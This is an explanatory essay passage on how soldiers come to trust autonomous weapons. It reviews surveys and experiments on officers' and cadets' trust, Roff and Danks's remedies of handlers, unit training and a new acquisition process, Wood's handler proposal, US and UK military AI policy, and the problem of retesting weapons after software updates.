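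### What soldiers' trust responds to

Surveys can measure how much trust soldiers feel, whether or not it is warranted. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) gives the full results of the experiment on American officers that the Modern War Institute had outlined two years earlier. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023 and received nearly 100 high-quality responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including precision, autonomy and the number of civilian deaths, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to values from 0 to 1.

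| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision (the lowest level offered) | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Officers were also warier of full autonomy when the technology carried out strikes. But they trusted manually operated technology less than technology under shared control, so their trust did not simply fall as autonomy rose. Whether allies or adversaries had also adopted the technology made no clear difference.

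Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one believes it will reliably perform as expected, and he equates this with Roff and Danks's trust based on predictability. None of the nine features described how well the officer understood the system's priorities, so the experiment did not test whether such understanding matters to soldiers. The officers were also a convenience sample, mostly aged 36 to 55 and far senior to the infantryman in the field. When Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023, they were more trusting than the officers and more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if these contributed most to the mission's success.

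That same month Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, which he called a serious problem. He and three colleagues had already found a similar "trust paradox" among the American public. According to PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI*, people supported AI they did not trust for reasons that included a fear of missing out, a hope that later versions would be more trustworthy, and a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks. Officers may have the same reasons, and may also be under orders. If Lushenko is right, militaries may not show the restraint that Danks expected of them, and soldiers working alongside an autonomous weapon cannot assume that their superiors trust it.

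### Too much trust and too little

People often trust machines more than they should. Christianson and colleagues cite research in which drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the vehicle in front, and they describe Tesla drivers who fell asleep with Autopilot engaged. A machine's good record can make this worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a review which found that people made errors by following automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The test results that justify relying on a weapon in familiar conditions may therefore also make soldiers slower to notice that conditions have changed.

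Too little trust can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Kahn and colleagues measured both errors by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers examined the easier rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets followed bad advice in 3.9 per cent of these cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other group.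 Both groups rejected good advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of cases, though some participants may have done so only because they felt sure of their own answer.

The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds compared with the public's 52, but they were still less likely to follow bad advice after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI may explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps, but their study design cannot establish this.

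The cadets also responded to what they heard about testing, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when it was still undergoing them. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was reasonable for the cadets to give weight to testing. But the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description had no connection with its quality, and the cadets could not have known this. A soldier who hears that a new weapon has passed extensive tests is in much the same position, unless someone shows him what the tests covered.

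## The three remedies and later military practice

Roff and Danks list their three changes in the slides but do not name them in the abstract. An army could give the weapon a specialist handler, as it does with a dog. It could train the weapon with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could develop and buy weapons through a new process, "so everyone understands the AWSs & their uses". Roff and Danks add that soldiers may need all three.

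The Centre for Military Ethics attributes a different list to the article: better training for operators, transparent design and continuing evaluation. The slides are probably the better guide, though Roff and Danks may have revised the list before publication. The slides are in their own words, and each remedy addresses one of the three practices they blame. A handler changes deployment, exercises with the unit change training, and the new process changes acquisition. The Centre matches each item on its list to a British defence policy of 2024, which may have influenced its summary. Its list leaves out the handler and the unit, and so omits the idea that soldiers learn about a weapon by spending time with it.

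### A handler for each weapon

Dog handlers do not know what goes on in a dog's mind, but after months together they can often tell when the dog is about to misbehave. A soldier who could get to know a machine in a similar way would have some of the understanding that soldiers now lack. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) also recommends working dogs and mercenaries as more useful comparisons for autonomous weapons than the robots of science fiction.

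Wood develops the comparison into a full proposal, which he calls "humans-as-handlers". He prefers it to two analogies other writers have used. Wood thinks child soldiers are a poor comparison for autonomous weapons because children are too unpredictable and the wrong of using them in war distorts the discussion. The centaur, half man and half horse, is a poor model for teams of people and machines because it is a single creature, whereas a machine may go against its user's wishes. A dog has its own dispositions, which training shapes. Told to fetch, a Labrador trained for hunting runs straight to the object, while one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure that the person is safe. A soldier who tells a robot to clear a room similarly needs to know how it is disposed to carry out the order.

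Wood wants handlers involved long before battle. At the design stage, engineers can make a system's processes easier to inspect, though Wood warns that a machine's explanations may create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. During training, handlers should see what data the system learns from and what mistakes it makes, and they should try to trick or "break" it. An army cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger, and Wood thinks the same is true of a trained AI. During deployment, an officer gives the order, but the handler judges whether the machine can carry it out lawfully under the current conditions, and halts the strike if it cannot. After the mission, the handler helps technicians find faults and has some say in any retraining.

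The handler is also responsible for what the machine does, much as the keeper of a dangerous animal has long been in law. This is fairer than blaming an ordinary operator, because the handler has seen the machine fail and has the authority to hold it back. But the rules must firmly support him in using that authority, for example when he is a corporal refusing to release a weapon that his colonel wants in action.

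Wood's case for familiarity is weaker than his account of responsibility. He points out that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. This is evidence that familiarity produces trust, but the trust may not be warranted. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners can sense when something is wrong but are not always good at predicting what their pets will do. He adds that prediction takes some technical knowledge too.

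The training stage is also hard to copy. A handler can watch a dog learn one exercise at a time, whereas a neural network learns through automatic adjustments to a vast number of internal values, and the army may then install the result in thousands of machines. A few handlers could follow the training closely, but most would have to learn about it second-hand.

Wood himself notes other differences. A dog's mistake affects only its surroundings, but one fault can spread through networked machines across a whole force. A machine may also fail because of corrupted training data or electronic jamming rather than panic, so the handler has to watch for different signs.

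Soldiers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a 2009 news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a damaged robot to the repair shop in tears and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a machine. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a piece of software and loading it into a replaceable vehicle before the mission, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

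Wood doubts that a machine could be sincere. Dogs can show sincerity, but soldiers may dismiss a machine's friendly signals as mere programming. This doubt matters less for Roff and Danks, because their argument does not require a machine to have good intentions.

An infantryman who has to cross open ground beside the weapon can trust its handler's judgement as he would trust a medic from another unit, because the army vouches for both. Soldiers near a leashed dog need not understand it, since the handler can pull it back, but an autonomous weapon may be out of sight or too fast for anyone to stop, however good its handler is. Danks told Increment that an off button is a weakness, because the enemy will try to press it. He wants a person to make a real decision before the mission starts, knowing that it may be impossible to recall the system. The handler must therefore forecast how the weapon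 will behave. If the battle changes ten minutes later, the infantryman is depending on a forecast made for different conditions.

Armed forces also want autonomy partly so that a few people can run many machines, and assigning a handler to each machine would defeat that purpose. One handler could perhaps serve a whole group of machines with identical software, but could not watch them all at once.

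The US Navy has created a career field with some features of a handler's job. Robotics Warfare Specialists, a role announced in 2024, operate and maintain uncrewed vessels, aircraft and ground vehicles. Chief Petty Officer Christian Butler told the Navy's magazine *Surface Warfare* that he used to repair electronics without necessarily operating them, but is now expected "to operate the system you just fixed" (Sanders, 2025). Combining the two jobs fits Wood's wish for handlers to take part in repairs. But these sailors specialise in a technology, whereas a dog handler specialises in a particular dog, and the Navy's stated aim was to build technical expertise, not to solve a problem of trust. In April 2025 the Navy was still working out how to train them.

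### Training with the whole unit

If the whole unit trained with the weapon, the infantryman would not have to take the handler's word for how it behaves, but how much he learned would depend on the training. Suppose a platoon trains for a month with a machine that stops firing whenever a soldier crosses in front of it, and everyone comes to count on this. If they know only that it stops, they have reliability-based trust, and the machine may keep firing in smoke when they expect it to stop. If an instructor has told them that it stops when its camera recognises a human outline, they can work out that smoke is dangerous even though they never trained in it.

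The explanation matters because exercises cannot cover everything. Human recruits also get to know one another in boot camp by being tired and frightened together. A machine gets neither tired nor frightened, so shared exercises could even make matters worse if they encouraged soldiers to think it has feelings like their own.

Low-stakes missions would let soldiers discover such errors with little harm. The article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* applies Roff and Danks's two kinds of trust to testing and recommends deploying AI weapons gradually. It quotes a proposal for "graded autonomy", under which a system takes on riskier unsupervised tasks step by step, as junior doctors do. Armed forces could also certify a few of a weapon's functions for use while they kept testing the rest. But an enemy has little reason to use its best tricks against a minor supply run, so success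 there is weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a major battle.

Joint training would require enough machines for units to practise with in peacetime, and commanders would have to repeat it as soldiers joined and left. Replacements who arrive during a war will have missed this training, though they may need it most.

American policy goes some way towards this remedy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, makes one under secretary responsible for policy on training whole units, as well as individuals, with autonomous weapons. Its more specific duties cover fewer people. The services must certify that operators are suitably trained, and ensure that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The directive does not guarantee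 the same for riflemen who only fight nearby. Wood observes that it also does not explore how operators and commanders are to gain the "appropriate understanding" it demands.

### A new way to develop and buy weapons

An instructor cannot explain why a weapon stops firing unless its developers have found out and told him. The third remedy would make this part of the developers' job. Soldiers would then learn the weapon's priorities from the people best placed to explain them. Without that knowledge, the other two remedies can give soldiers little more than experience of how the weapon has behaved so far.

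Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe how this could work in a convoy of partly driverless trucks. A soldier at the wheel of one truck needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers can let him ask the system "what if" questions and get answers in his own language, but buyers have to include this feature in the original requirements so that designers build it and testers check it. Konaev and colleagues consider such engineering necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on the people involved and their circumstances. They found that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines.

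In his Increment interview, Danks similarly said that developers should work out how to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't. To protect the system against deception, they would also have to ask questions outside the normal development process.

How much soldiers need to understand about an autonomous weapon depends on what it is for. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) offers the Pentagon a framework for deciding when, where and how to use such weapons, and applies it to three missions: striking critical targets, protection, and denying terrain to the enemy. Few soldiers need to know the priorities of a weapon that denies terrain if it operates where its own side's troops never go, but more may need to know those of a weapon that protects a base and works among them all day. If buyers settle the mission early, they can also decide early which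 soldiers to teach about the weapon and how much.

Teaching "everyone", as the slides propose, would be difficult because companies guard their designs and armed forces classify details of their weapons. A captured soldier who knows that a robot treats people as unarmed until it sees a weapon could tell the enemy how to get past it. Careful development also takes time, and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that states that feel threatened by a rival's AI weapons may rush their own into service without enough testing.

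A better process may also fail if the organisation using it does not change. Roff said in her Carnegie Council podcast that even the best system will not be used as its designers intended unless the organisation is culturally prepared for it and trains its operators well. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise argue that building trust in military AI requires changes in command structures, culture and leadership.

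Parts of Directive 3000.09 resemble the third remedy. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that a weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. Its technology and data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that this requirement was new in 2023 and connects it with the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. But a weapon could meet the requirement if engineers understood it, even if the infantry did not. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, when soldiers may have had the least time to get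 to know a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the directive did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

Britain's rules are broader and cover all military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, requires designers to provide explicit ways for the relevant people to understand a system, and staff who work with AI to have suitable qualifications and experience. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it. The ministry accepts that an autonomous system's individual actions may be unpredictable even when its overall activity is not, which is close to Roff and Danks's starting point. It also calls the policy an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to the UK Defence Journal, each major organisation in the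 ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI by the time of a 2025 progress report. This makes it clearer who must ensure that the rules are followed, but it does not in itself help soldiers understand a weapon.

The Centre for Military Ethics describes JSP 936 as informed by concerns like Roff and Danks's. This description is not evidence that their article influenced JSP 936, since many people inside and outside the armed forces had the same worries about unpredictable AI.

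### When a weapon changes after testing

All three remedies work best if soldiers go into combat with the same weapon they got to know earlier. An update can suddenly change a weapon's behaviour, and a system that learns may change without one.

The Department of Defense requires further testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational trials, to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new "operating states", which might include searching, tracking or waiting for orders. A change in the weapon's state transition matrix, which records how it can move from one state to another, may require them to test the whole system again. A weapon with ten states has up to 10 × 9 = 90 moves between them. Adding one state raises the maximum to 11 × 10 = 110, so testers can have 20 more moves to examine, each of which might occur in many different surroundings.

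A changed weapon needs new senior approval only if it differs enough from the old one to fall outside the earlier approval. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that it is difficult to decide when a series of changes has in effect produced a new weapon. Several small updates could each pass as minor but together change the weapon a great deal.

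Some earlier test results still apply after an update. If the update affects only the radio, for example, tests of the gun still count as long as engineers can show that the two do not interact. This is harder to show for a neural network, because retraining it on new examples can change how it handles old ones. The new version may then need a full set of tests, because a short retest can miss faults. A weapon that failed in one trial out of ten would still get through 30 trials without a failure about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

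*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes building ethical principles into weapons testing and assuring commanders and operators that a weapon acts in accordance with them, which would give them confidence in its values as well as its reliability. But a soldier who receives this assurance still has to trust the testers. He has not learned how the weapon weighs competing considerations, so he has little basis for judging whether an update has changed that weighting.

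Familiarity with a weapon can lose its value faster than test results do, and may even become dangerous. A handler who has spent a year with one version has instincts that fit how it behaves. After an update, those instincts may lead him to release the weapon when a newcomer would hesitate. Wood's remedy for excessive attachment adds to this risk because it makes the software, the part most likely to change, the handler's lasting partner. The Department of Defense sensibly requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, but this also adds to the risk, because each correction may leave soldiers with a machine they know less well. The services must review their training periodically, but the directive does not tie those reviews to updates.

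If each machine learns separately in the field, initially identical machines will come to behave differently, and soldiers who know one will know less about the others. If the machines share what they learn, a lesson from one battle could alter all of them before any handler has seen the result.

Knowledge of a weapon's priorities should remain more useful after an update than a feel for its habits, as long as someone tells soldiers what has changed. If a handler hears that the new version still treats unidentified people as unarmed but no longer pauses at doorways, he can keep most of what he knows and warn the platoon to stay clear of doors. Under Wood's proposal, he would probably already know this from taking part in the retraining, but the infantrymen would need to hear it from him before they next entered a building with the machine.
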